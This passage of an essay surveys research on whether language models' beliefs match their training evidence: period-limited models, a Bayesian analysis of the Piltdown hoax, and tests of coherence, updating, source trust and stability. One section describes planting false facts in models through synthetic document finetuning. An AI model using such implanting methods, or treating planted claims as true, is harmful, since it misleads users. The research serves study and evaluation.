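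One alternative is to keep the flawed text and label it. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes adding web addresses to training documents.

The researchers trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on three different web corpora, and the addresses improved average performance on ten general tasks with each corpus. A user could also steer the trained model by starting a prompt with an address. The ten tasks don't test how well a model weighs sources, but the addresses provide a direct way to connect a page with its site's record, which ordinary training text lacks.

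Developers can also add corrections to the training text. Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, fine-tuned models from four families on a mixture in which 5–10% of the tokens were false claims paired with corrections. The models' accuracy on TruthfulQA rose by 12 percentage points, and their rate of rejecting misinformation rose by 30 points. The corrections give a model defeaters it may have missed or forgotten. But the training could just teach the model to distrust claims that sound like misinformation, which would be less useful when an unlikely-sounding claim is true.

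### Is this a reasonable way to weigh evidence?

Training resembles reasonable weighing of evidence when the cues an ideal reader would use also help to predict text. A source that is usually right will often agree with other accurate documents, so learning to rely on it improves a model's predictions. Scattered errors are hard to predict, and accurate statements easily outnumber them. The effect of source reliability was stronger in larger models, so these similarities may be stronger still in today's best models.

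But text can be predictable for reasons unrelated to truth. Believers in a conspiracy theory repeat one another's claims, cite the same documents and use the same phrases, so a model can predict their writing well by learning what they tend to say. Whether it also learns that they are wrong depends on how often that knowledge helps it predict other text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues similarly worry that common misunderstandings which seem to support one another could mislead a model about whom to trust.

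So the frequency of a falsehood in the corpus may explain why a model believes it, but doesn't make the belief reasonable. The belief is reasonable only if an ideal reader would also hold it after allowing for copies, unreliable sources and corrections. On present evidence, training makes these allowances only partly, and it is weakest on copies and corrections, which matter most for popular myths.

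## What do models believe when researchers control what they read?

For most models we can't tell what an ideal reader of the corpus would believe, because hardly anyone knows what the corpus contains. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the text themselves. Some train a model from scratch only on text written up to a certain date. Others further train a finished model on documents that assert something false. Either way, they know enough about the model's evidence to predict some of the mistakes it could reasonably make.

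### Models that stop in the past

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. The researchers also trained a "modern twin" on recent web pages, using the same design and amount of computation. Talkie scored lower than its twin on tests of knowledge, but the gap roughly halved once the researchers removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. The twin serves as a control, since a mistake that both models make probably doesn't come from the old text.

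To check the cutoff, Levine and colleagues measured how surprising talkie found nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events:

surprise = −log₂ P(description) / length in bytes

If a model assigns a probability of 2^−120 to a 100-byte description of an event, its surprise is 1.2 bits per byte. Talkie's surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, then levelled off for later events.

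In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 54 billion tokens of text ending in 1913, nearly 98% of them from books in Harvard's library. They then tested it on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Its surprisal, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model, also rose around the cutoff, while a modern Llama model's stayed roughly flat.

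The model in *TimeCapsule* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026) is smaller, and its training texts stop earlier, covering 1800 to 1875. It responds to unfamiliar things with guesses in the style of the period, and once described a computer as a "hypertrophied lung". Grigorian and Yaghoobian value these answers for what they reveal about Victorian associations between ideas. Believing that a computer is a kind of lung would be unreasonable even for 1875, when a computer was a person who did calculations.

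Luo and colleagues also asked all three models to explain and date 1,744 events that a modern model could explain and date correctly. The figures in brackets include answers that got the year wrong but contained other correct information.

| Model | Text ends | Events recalled from before the cutoff | Events recalled from after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 34.5% (53.3%) | 0.0% (0.9%) |
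| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% (20.3%) | 0.1% (0.6%) |
| TimeCapsule | 1875 | 0.0% (0.5%) | 0.0% (0.0%) |

These tests show whether a model knows about its own period and is ignorant of later ones, but not which of its period's falsehoods it believes. Low recall makes those beliefs harder to identify, since there is little point in asking a model for its view of a controversy it can't recall.

### When later text gets in

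Talkie's 0.9% is only about nine events out of 1,025. But a model that fails to recall half of the well-known events before its cutoff was probably trained on text about more later events than it can recall. A single leaked document can also matter a great deal if it exposes a hoax. An earlier version of talkie could name the US president in 1936 and some of the laws he signed, and the current one can recall a little about the Second World War and the division of Germany.

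Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the library's records, which date some journals by the year the series began. A volume from the 1960s could therefore carry a Victorian date.

Dating is harder still for old Chinese books, which often have no date. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, wanted to train a model on Chinese text written before 1840, and first dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. This method wrongly matched the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting corpus contained little from after 1644 except scattered modern material. When Liu gave the model a list of emperors' reign names ending with the one in use in 1840, the model added the next one.

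Liu then had an AI model date the books from their titles and opening text, removed suspicious paragraphs, and trained a new model with 983 million parameters. A further check still found at least four books that were probably too recent, and a medical classic with 2,741 editor's notes from 1924.

Liu tested the new model on histories compiled after 1840 and compared its surprise with that of a modern model. Its surprise was 0.96 times the modern model's for events up to 1820 and 1.33 times for events after 1840, so the ratio rose by 38%. For modern models compared in the same way, the ratio hardly rose. But the new model's rise began in the 1820s, because the court chronicles in the corpus end in 1820 and officials did not compile the next set until 1856. The model therefore has no single cutoff year. The corpus contains little evidence about the two decades before 1840, so an ideal reader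 of it would also be less confident about them.

Old text also has to be transcribed from paper, and the software often makes mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, training on conventional machine transcriptions gave only 30% of the performance of training on human ones. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer AI transcription is more accurate but sometimes inserts modern facts. If a scientist's objection was transcribed as gibberish, the model never had that evidence, even though the printed book contains it. Anyone judging the model should therefore search the transcribed text it was trained on.

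Post-training can also introduce modern influences. A modern Claude model rated talkie's answers during training, and afterward the smaller version of talkie answered in lists, as chatbots do. Luo and colleagues avoided this by training TypewriterLM only on responses built from the words of a passage written before 1913, plus a few function words such as "the".

### Why not tell a modern model to forget?

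Telling an existing model to answer as if it were 1930 would be much easier. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested such instructions and found that they work only some of the time. Asai, Lin and colleagues then tried to improve them in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026). They told Llama 3.3 70B that its knowledge stopped in or before the year of a historical event, then asked whether the event had ever happened. Across 900 events, the model correctly answered "no" 72% of the time with a plain instruction. This rose to about 90% when it first had to restate its cutoff and recall relevant facts from before it.

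The instruction works less well when the later knowledge affects an answer indirectly. On questions about what would have followed if later events were unknown, GPT-4o chose the right answer 51% of the time with the plain instruction and 66% with the improved one. Asking it to think step by step reduced its accuracy to 25%, perhaps because reasoning brought up the facts the model was supposed to ignore. This is a serious problem for judging beliefs, because a modern model could avoid mentioning that a fossil was a forgery and still find the early sceptics more convincing than the evidence at the time justified.

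Training a model to play a historical character doesn't solve the problem either. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to do this, and it spoke in character almost perfectly but defended the character's false beliefs only 14% of the time when challenged. More intensive character training raised that rate to 62% and moved the probe's scores for those beliefs about an eighth of the way from false to true, but the model still had all its knowledge from after the character's time.

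Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, prefer period-limited models for similar reasons, but warn that such a model doesn't establish what people at the time believed, because surviving books and newspapers are a biased sample of past opinion. This bias matters less for judging whether a model's beliefs are reasonable, which depends on what the surviving text supports.

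### What should a model from 1930 believe about Piltdown Man?

In December 1912, the Geological Society of London heard about fragments of a human-like skull and an ape-like jaw from Piltdown in Sussex. Scientific American's *Piltdown Man and the Dualist Contention* explains that the find matched the human ancestor scientists then expected, one that had a large brain and an ape's jaw and lived in Europe. In 1953, scientists showed that the fossils were forgeries.

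A model trained on text up to 1930 would have read plenty in favour of Piltdown Man. In August 1913 the Manchester Guardian reported that everyone except some supposedly jealous German anthropologists accepted the skull as the earliest human relic in Europe (reprinted in The Browser's *Daily Letter 164*). According to Clark University, most English scientists accepted Piltdown Man. Science News published *Piltdown Man Earliest Human Being* in January 1930, the last year of talkie's training text. Belief continued after the cutoff. In *Revival of the Piltdown Controversy*, Keith (1931) assigned another skull, found in London, to the Piltdown type.

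But experts disagreed in print from the start. David Waterston in 1913 and Gerrit Miller in 1915 argued that the jaw and skull came from different creatures, and Miller thought the jaw was a chimpanzee's. Aleš Hrdlička, who had handled both, had "a strong impression that the two may not belong together" (quoted in *Scientists doubted the Piltdown hoax from the beginning*), but unlike Miller, he thought the jaw probably belonged to a human ancestor. Miller returned to the subject in a 1929 survey. In May 1930 a newspaper article, *The Missing Link*, reported his opinion that the known fossils were too fragmentary to settle what they were.

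The best reply to the sceptics was that their view required a coincidence. If Miller was right, an ape unknown in Ice Age Europe had left its jaw beside a human skull that had lost its own. Miller's *Jaw of Piltdown Man* quoted William King Gregory's objection that an ape didn't fit what was known of Europe's animals and climate in that period, from which diggers had found thousands of other mammal remains. In 1917 Arthur Smith Woodward announced similar fragments from a second site nearby, which made a coincidence even harder to accept. A hoax would explain both finds, and Gregory had mentioned in 1914 that some people suspected one, though he didn't believe it himself.

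Suppose that before the second find, a careful reader had a credence of 0.35 that the bones came from one creature, 0.60 that they came from two by coincidence, and 0.05 that someone had planted them. Suppose also that the second find was equally likely if the creature was real or if a forger was at work, but only a fifth as likely if the first find was a coincidence. The 0.60 then shrinks to 0.12, and the three figures add up to 0.52. Dividing each by 0.52 gives:

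- one creature: 0.35 / 0.52 ≈ 0.67
- coincidence: 0.12 / 0.52 ≈ 0.23
- forgery: 0.05 / 0.52 ≈ 0.10

The second find convinced many people that Piltdown Man was real, but it should also have doubled their suspicion of forgery. Then in 1925 Raymond Dart described a South African fossil with a small brain and human-like teeth, which counted against Piltdown Man because it suggested that large brains had evolved late. A final credence of about 0.6 in Piltdown Man seems fair, and a sensible judge could defend anything from 0.5 to 0.75.

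Talkie's training text was almost all in English, so it would have included more of the English enthusiasm than of the German doubts. An ideal reader of the same text couldn't know the German arguments either, but would notice that English scientists had a patriotic reason to want the earliest human to be English.

To score a model, we could ask it whether the jaw and skull belonged to one early human, measure its credence that they did, and square the difference between that credence and 0.6. The table compares this score with the usual accuracy score, where the correct answer is 0.

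| Model's credence that Piltdown Man was real | Error measured against the truth | Error measured against the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.3025 |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.9025 | 0.1225 |

The model with a credence of 0.05 is the most accurate and the least reasonable. If we saw a credence that low, we should first check whether text from after 1953 had leaked into the training data. We should also check that the model can recall the dispute, and give the same questions to the modern twin, whose credence should be close to 0.

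The wording of the questions could affect the result. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a common-sense test in the prose of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40% and a modern model's fell from 66% to 54%. So the questions should be in the English of the 1920s. The judges also have to separate a model's style from its opinion. Under the stricter rules in *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026), a text about astronomy counts as Earth-centred only if it clearly puts a stationary Earth at the centre, and old-fashioned vocabulary isn't enough. Likewise, the judges shouldn't count a mention of "the Piltdown skull" in period prose as a claim that the skull and jaw belong together.

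Nobody seems to have published a test like this on Piltdown Man. The closest work is by Sturgeon and colleagues, who used modern models to study the beliefs of Darwin and other historical figures.

### Planting a false fact

A period-limited model learns whatever falsehoods people believed in its period. Researchers who want to choose the falsehood can plant it through synthetic document finetuning, as Stewart Slocum and colleagues did in *Believe It or Not*. For each false claim, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true. An AI model then generated news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

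They wanted to know how deeply the model believed each claim, and measured this in three ways:

- **Use in related tasks.** One false claim was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, then checked which temperature its answers assumed.
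- **Resistance to challenge.** They told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find errors in a text that stated the false claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns.
- **Internal representation.** They trained ordinary probes on general knowledge and checked whether these read the false claim as true. They also built a stricter probe, using a smaller model with 20 false and 20 true facts implanted in it. This probe looked for any consistent difference between the false facts and true ones.

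The table gives the results for the four grades of plausibility.

| Grade | Example | Used in related tasks? | Withstood challenge? | Detected by the strict probe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually | Usually | Never |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually | Usually | In two cases out of five |
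| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Usually | Usually | Always |
| Blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Less often | Often not | Always |

Putting the false claim in the prompt instead also led the model to use it in related tasks, but the model often abandoned it when challenged. Editing the model's weights directly worked less well and rarely produced a belief consistent with the model's other answers.

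More thinking made little difference. Slocum and colleagues planted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason, and had it think critically for up to about 1,200 tokens. It sometimes mentioned that the usual advice for cakes was 350°F but still settled on the planted 450°F.

### Would a reasonable reader do the same?

Bayes' rule supports the general pattern. Suppose the new documents are 1,000 times as likely to appear if a claim is true as if it is false. A claim that starts at odds of 1 to 10 ends at 100 to 1, a credence of 0.99. One that starts at 1 to 10 million ends at 1 to 10,000, and a reader should still reject it. A reader can therefore reasonably accept a new story about a trade bloc but reject a new law of gravity.

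The likeness is closest for events after the cutoff. Slocum and colleagues planted the claim that surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, hadn't happened. The model often favoured the false version before any extra training. This was reasonable for the same reason that a model with a 2024 cutoff can reasonably believe the Riemann hypothesis is unproved.

The case for calling the model's beliefs reasonable is weaker for events before the cutoff. Dustin Johnson joined LIV Golf in 2022, as news outlets reported at the time. An ideal reader would weigh those reports against the new documents and notice that thousands of documents agreed on the same unusual details, which correctly suggests that they had a common source. The model seems to have given the new documents far more weight than they deserved.

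The model also treats absurd claims differently from a doubtful person. After training on the false law of gravity, it used the law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text. A person with a credence of 0.2 in the law would be doubtful in both cases.

The biggest difference is how the model responds to reasons for doubt. A warning that it has just been trained on something false is an undercutting defeater, like the notice on the station clock. Suppose a reader's credence in the cake temperature is 0.95, and such a warning is ten times as likely to accompany a question about a planted falsehood as one about a true belief. The warning then lowers the reader's odds from 19:1 to 1.9:1, a credence of about 0.66. In the experiment, the warning lowered the model's belief only slightly. In the debates, the model often answered explicit contradictions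 with more details from the planted story.

Slocum and colleagues count this resistance as a sign of deep belief, which suits their aim of testing whether planted claims behave like ordinary knowledge. But a deep belief can be unreasonable, and a model that gives in to a good argument may have held its belief deeply. Some resistance is sensible, since a model that stopped believing Paris is the capital of France whenever a user claimed to have tampered with its training would be easy to fool. To judge reasonableness, researchers would have to test whether the model yields more to good challenges than to bad ones.

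### Does the model believe it or play along?

A model could also pass many of these tests by acting as if the claim were true. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that checking whether a model has adopted a planted belief requires the same methods as checking any other belief. The doubts about role-play and changes of context therefore remain.

The probes don't remove these doubts. Ordinary probes classified a false claim as true even when the researchers had only put it in the prompt, and the model often abandoned such claims under pressure. The strict probe may make the opposite mistake and classify claims the model believes as false. Slocum and colleagues found that their synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe may have detected this instead of disbelief. They tried to control for such differences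 by implanting true facts as well.

Other evidence suggests that planted facts differ from those learned in ordinary training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that finetuning a model on a narrow subject changes its activations even on the first few tokens of random text, and that these changes can reveal the subject. A model that learned a falsehood from scattered pages in pre-training might have no such trace.

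In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe whatever claim appeared in a marked part of its prompt. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on documents about many false facts, placing the relevant fact before each document, and tested it on false facts it had not seen in training. On simple questions, the model treated these as its own knowledge 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 facts, and 86% after training on 10,000.

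Their measure counts an answer as a failure if the model mentions that the claim came from the prompt. This makes sense for their purpose, but a careful reader should often name the source of a doubtful claim. Facts from after the model's training cutoff scored lower than they did with ordinary synthetic document finetuning, because the model tended to attribute them to the prompt. By the standard of reasonableness, that attribution looks like an improvement.

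Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for using the claim without mentioning its source. They acknowledge that this could have taught it to stop mentioning the prompt without changing what it believed. So they also used a tool that translates the model's activations into words. When the original model processed a false claim, words such as "false" and "wrong" came up often. In the trained models, these words were about as rare for false claims as for true ones. This is some evidence that the trained models believed the claims, though a model that had stopped checking claims from the prompt might produce the same result.

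Planting facts can also affect a model's judgment about other things. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether things like Hogwarts and an invented river were real. Models trained in the ordinary way on a single false fact became worse at telling real things from fictional ones, while the model that took its facts from the prompt kept most of this ability. By contrast, *what happens when you train models on false facts* found that unrelated beliefs in a Llama model stayed mostly stable. If planting one falsehood makes a model worse at judging what is real, its other errors are weak evidence of how a model would reason after reading the same falsehood in an ordinary corpus.

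## How can the reasonableness of a belief be tested?

Most people who want to judge a model's beliefs can't control its training data and often don't know what is in it. They can still check whether the model's beliefs agree with one another, how they change with new evidence, and how accurate its forecasts are. Each test misses some kinds of unreasonable belief, so a belief has to pass several before the results are good evidence that it is reasonable.

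### Do the beliefs agree with one another?

Coherence is the easiest thing to test, because the tester needs neither the corpus nor the right answer. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure it in money. They showed 15 models a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked, in separate conversations, how likely various returns were on the next day. In one especially incoherent set of answers, a small fall had a probability of 40.00%, a small rise 38.33%, and a small change in either direction 81.67%. The last figure should have been the sum of the other two, 78.33%. Someone betting at these odds could back the fall and the rise separately, bet against the combination, and win whatever happened. With a dollar of stakes split equally among the three bets, the sure profit is

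(0.8167 − 0.4000 − 0.3833) / 3 ≈ 0.011

or about one cent. The largest profit of this kind averaged 0.2 cents per dollar for the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, and 20 cents for the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models also tended to forecast more accurately (a rank correlation of 0.91). But coherence depended heavily on the prompt, and irrelevant details could make a model's answers ten times more incoherent.

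Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven newer models on questions that depend on something the model has to infer, such as whether a source is careful. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 that a source is careful. It thinks the source's report has a 0.9 chance of being true if the source is careful and 0.4 if it is careless. Its credence in the report should then be

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75

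If the model answers 0.6 when asked about the report directly, at least one of its answers has to change. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came within two percentage points of consistency on average. In all seven models, larger gaps tended to come with larger errors, so a gap is a useful sign of likely error even when nobody knows the right answer.

A model can also learn incoherent beliefs from documents that are each consistent. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, trained 60 small models on an artificial language that can express only the order of things. Each corpus was written by fifteen simulated authors, who were each consistent but disagreed with one another. The trained models broke several rules of probability and logic, perhaps because they settled each sentence separately, as if by a vote. Suppose one author puts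 three items in the order ABC, another BCA, and a third CAB. Two of the three put A before B, two put B before C, and two put C before A, so a model that sided with the majority on each pair would hold three beliefs that can't all be true.

An ideal reader who trusted the authors equally would have a credence of 2/3 that A comes before B, 2/3 that B comes before C, and 1/3 that A comes before C. These credences are coherent, but one of Betz and Richardson's measures would penalize them because it requires the last to be at least the product of the other two, 4/9. They acknowledge that this rule goes beyond the laws of probability. Anyone using a coherence test should check that it doesn't penalize reasonable uncertainty.

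The models became more coherent after further training on sentences they had generated themselves, mixed with some of the original text. This gave them no new evidence, so a model can evidently make its beliefs more coherent without making them better supported. It could also make its other beliefs fit a falsehood. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. *Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling* (2026) explains that Donald Davidson, for a similar reason, thought beliefs need constraints from outside as well as coherence. The model that learned from a rewritten corpus that Sydney is the capital of Australia would pass every test in this section so far, and so would a model that had made the claim up and adjusted its other beliefs to match.

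### Does confidence move with the evidence?

In *From Evidence to Belief*, Minsu Kim and colleagues tested whether evidence shifts a model's confidence in the right direction. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o science questions, first alone and then with various passages, and recorded how confident each model was in its answer. Evidence for an answer should raise confidence in it, evidence against it should lower confidence, and an irrelevant passage should make no difference.

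| Passage supplied with the question | GPT-3.5's confidence | GPT-4o's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.851 | 0.925 |
| Correct evidence | 0.943 | 0.986 |
| Evidence contradicting the right answer | 0.827 | 0.875 |
| Correct evidence, with half of it also contradicted | 0.945 | 0.977 |
| Irrelevant passage | 0.714 | 0.861 |

Only correct evidence clearly affected both models as it should. Both lost more confidence after an irrelevant passage than after one that contradicted the right answer. Adding contradictions to the correct evidence hardly affected either model.

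The result for contradicting evidence is hard to interpret because the models reported their confidence in whichever answer they gave. Suppose a model is 90% sure of one answer, reads a persuasive passage for another, and becomes 90% sure of that one. Its confidence in the first answer has fallen sharply, but the recorded confidence is still 90%. Something like this may have happened on a set of maths problems, where contradicting evidence raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 0.74 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. A better test would track a model's confidence in one fixed claim and use newer models, since both models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

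The size of the change matters as well as its direction. If a claim starts at 0.5 and the new evidence is four times as likely if the claim is true, the credence should rise to 0.8. A model that went to 0.51 or 0.99 would still have moved the right way. To measure size, Betz and Richardson used the rule

new credence in a claim = old credence in the claim, supposing the evidence to be true

Betz and Richardson recorded what each model would have believed if a certain sentence were true. They then trained the model on that sentence, which contradicted something every author in its earlier training data had agreed on. When training also included the model's own generated text, its credences moved towards the recorded values but never matched them. Betz and Richardson describe the models as, at most, "noisy Bayesian agents". When training included only the new sentence, the models learned it,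 but their other beliefs became badly incoherent.

This rule judges a model by its own earlier credences, so those credences must be coherent. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) therefore treats coherence as a prerequisite for comparing a model with an ideal Bayesian reasoner. But coherent credences can still be absurd. Suppose a model begins with a credence of 0.999 that horoscopes predict earthquakes, then reads a study whose results are four times as likely if they don't. Its credence should fall to about 0.996. A model that reported this figure would have updated correctly, but its belief would still be unreasonable.

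### Does the model trust the right sources?

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested how much a source's reliability affects what a model accepts. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told them that a named news site had given a figure, and asked again. The figure was sometimes right and sometimes two or three times too high or too low. Over nearly 670,000 trials covering 132 sites, they compared the size of the change in the models' answers to the sites' published ratings.

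The correlation between a site's reliability and how far models moved in response to it was between 0.02 and 0.06, hardly better than chance. A site's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, though both effects were small. Newer and larger models were better at resisting false figures but no better at distinguishing reliable sources from unreliable ones. GPT-5's correlation was 0.03, half that of the older GPT-4o.

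Ashkinaze and colleagues then had the models rate each site before answering again, which separates misjudging a site from failing to act on that judgment. The models' ratings correlated at 0.41 with the published ones, so the models misjudged many sites, but their ratings were still somewhat informative. Their own ratings correlated at 0.46 with how far their answers moved, so they often failed to act on their own judgment. This second failure is unreasonable even if the published ratings are wrong, because a model that accepts figures from a website it distrusts is making a mistake by its own standards.

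Some of the low scores are excusable, because a model that already knows an answer shouldn't change its belief much, whatever the source. In over a quarter of the trials, models kept an answer that was right from the start. Two of the benchmark's other measures also mix reasonableness with accuracy. One rewards a model for never abandoning a correct answer when it reads a wrong figure. But if a model is only 60% sure of the answer and a reliable newspaper contradicts it, changing its mind may be reasonable.

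A source can be reliable on one subject and not on another. For *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Ruijia Guan invented a village with two river forecasters, one who was right in 18 of 20 weeks and one who was right in 10. Each then endorsed explanations of local events, such as that goat pens or spirits had caused a summer fever. Five of the six models tested gave natural explanations 18 to 30 points more credence (out of 100) when the better forecaster endorsed them. For explanations involving spirits, the difference was under 6 points. Four of those five models still gave the better forecaster's endorsement less weight on spirits than on natural causes when the prompt described a world in which spirits exist.

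It is hard to say whether this pattern is reasonable. Skill at predicting a river is weak evidence that someone understands fevers, so perhaps the models gave the better forecaster too much credit for the natural explanations. The test shows how far the models extend trust from one subject to another, but someone still has to judge whether that is too far.

A model could do well on both tests and still believe the toaster hoax, since respectable newspapers repeated it and neither test varies whether one source copied another. Researchers could easily add this by giving a model three independent reports of a claim, then three that openly copied one press release, and checking whether its credence falls by about as much as it should. In the earlier worked example, the right credences were 88% for the independent reports and 31% for the copied ones.

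### When is stability a virtue?

A belief that a model drops as soon as a user objects is hardly worth having, so several researchers have tried to measure stability. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, define it by a belief's relation to the model's other opinions:

stability of P = share of the claims the model doesn't reject that leave it believing P when it supposes them true

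Suppose a model believes that Oslo is in Norway but hasn't ruled out that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief is less stable because it would have to give it up if it supposed that Oslo is in Sweden. Dies and colleagues used probes to estimate the stability of beliefs in 12 models, on three subjects each. Among beliefs of equal strength, the less stable ones changed more when challenged in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The margin of error excluded zero in only 11 of those 30, so the evidence for most individual combinations was weak.

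In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked instead at whether a model could also answer related questions. They took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30, then added misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer. Accuracy fell to 33.8%. In later tests, answers held up better when the model knew the related facts. In one comparison, accuracy fell by about 18% where the model knew those facts best and 29% where it knew them worst.

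Their score counts correct answers, so researchers would have to adapt it to study false beliefs, perhaps by checking whether the answers agree with one another. Even then, a good hoax might pass, because it can include related facts that are also invented. The fake biography of Alan MacMasters, for example, included where and when he supposedly worked.

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, challenged 16 models on five basic facts, including that the Earth is round and that 2 + 2 = 4. They gave no evidence against the facts themselves, but appealed to friendship in some challenges and argued in others that a language model can't really know anything. Every model eventually endorsed a falsehood or suspended judgment in at least one conversation, although some of the models from February 2026 held out longer than those from October 2025. A model may have been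 playing along without changing its belief.

Sokol and colleagues noticed that the models tended to give in when they couldn't answer an argument. This is often a mistake. Someone who can't find the flaw in Zeno's argument that motion is impossible can still reasonably believe that they walked to the shop. They have far better evidence that they walked than that every step of the argument is correct, so they should conclude that at least one step is wrong.

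But a stable belief can also be a stubborn one. Dies and colleagues say that an error which resists all counterevidence would be highly stable, and Xu and colleagues warn that training for stability could entrench mistakes. As with planted facts, a test should include both good challenges and bad ones. Imagine three models that start with the same credence in a false claim:

| | At the start | After a user insists it is false | After a convincing correction |
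|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Pliable model | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Reasonable model | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.10 |

A test needs both pressure and corrections, because the stubborn model would rank first if the test used only pressure, and the pliable model would be indistinguishable from the reasonable one if it used only corrections. The two kinds of challenge should be equally long and equally polite, so that the model can't pass by reacting to tone.

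A model may pass both tests without ever having had a good reason for its belief. For example, a model that invented a birthday for an obscure botanist might stick to it when a user merely denies it, but correct it immediately when shown a birth certificate with a different date.

### Do its forecasts come true?

Forecasts have an advantage as a test because nobody knows the outcome when the model answers. The correct answer can't have been in its training text, and the testers can't favour their own opinion. Andrews and Sarkar chose stock returns from after the release of GPT-OSS-120B for this reason, although some of the other models they tested had later training cutoffs and might have been trained on the results.

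The outcome of one forecast shows very little, as with HAWK's strength. Distinguishing good credences from slightly worse ones takes many forecasts. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.7 in each of a set of events, 70% of them happen, and a model always gives 0.6. Its Brier score is worse than an ideal reader's by only 0.01 on average. It would take about 340 independent events for that difference to reach twice its standard error.

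Forecast scores also depend on how much information a model has. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) points out that a stronger model can score worse than a weaker one if its training data ends earlier. To compare how well two models reason, testers should give both the same recent documents and choose questions where older knowledge helps little.

Many beliefs, including most beliefs about history, are never tested this way. Testers could turn some into forecasts by asking, for example, how likely someone is to expose a given biography as a hoax within five years. If a model gives each of 1,000 biographies a 2% chance, about 20 should be exposed. But a good hoax may last longer than five years, so a model could forecast exposures well and still misjudge how many biographies are false.

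### What would an ideal reader believe?

The most direct test is to work out what the evidence supports and compare the model's credence with that. This can be done exactly in artificial cases. Each of Potash's questions comes with a short set of records, such as a source's past successes and failures, and has a right answer that follows from how the records were made. The credences of GPT-6.1 Sol, the most coherent model, were on average four times as far from the right answers as from consistency with each other (0.34 against 0.08 in log-odds, or roughly 8 percentage points against 2 for credences near a half). Some of that error was unavoidable, because many records used words like "usually" and the right answer depended on numbers the model wasn't given.

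For real documents, a group of people has to serve as the ideal reader. A panel of experts could read the same file as the model, and nothing else, and each write down a credence before any discussion. If their credences ranged from 0.7 to 0.9, a model with a credence of 0.8 would pass and one with 0.99 would not. A wide range might mean that the evidence permits several attitudes, or that the experts read the file carelessly.

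Hindsight is as serious a problem for such a panel as for a modern model told to answer as if it were 1930. Testers can reduce it by using obscure claims, changing the names, and mixing false claims with true ones so that the experts can't guess which are false.

Software could do some of the reading. *ConflictScore* splits an answer into separate claims, labels each document by whether it supports, contradicts or is irrelevant to each claim, and calculates the share of relevant documents that contradict the claim. If 5,000 pages repeated the museum's announcement of the forged fossil and 12 reported the forgery, that share would be about 0.2%, even though the 12 pages settle the matter. So the tool could find the pages a panel needs to read, but the panel would have to judge how much weight to give them.

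A model can also agree with the panel for a bad reason, like the model that believed a drug worked because of its advertisements instead of the trials. To detect this, researchers have to change the evidence and see whether the belief changes.

### Applying the tests to the toaster hoax

These tests fit together into a procedure. Here is how it would work for the belief that Alan MacMasters invented the electric toaster.

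| Step | What the testers do | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the credence | Ask about MacMasters in several wordings, and set tasks whose answers depend on who invented the toaster | Any model |
| Check coherence | Compare the credence that he invented the toaster with the credence that he existed, which should be at least as high | Any model |
| Find the evidence | Search the corpus for pages on MacMasters and on early toasters, group the copies and look for the exposure | An open corpus |
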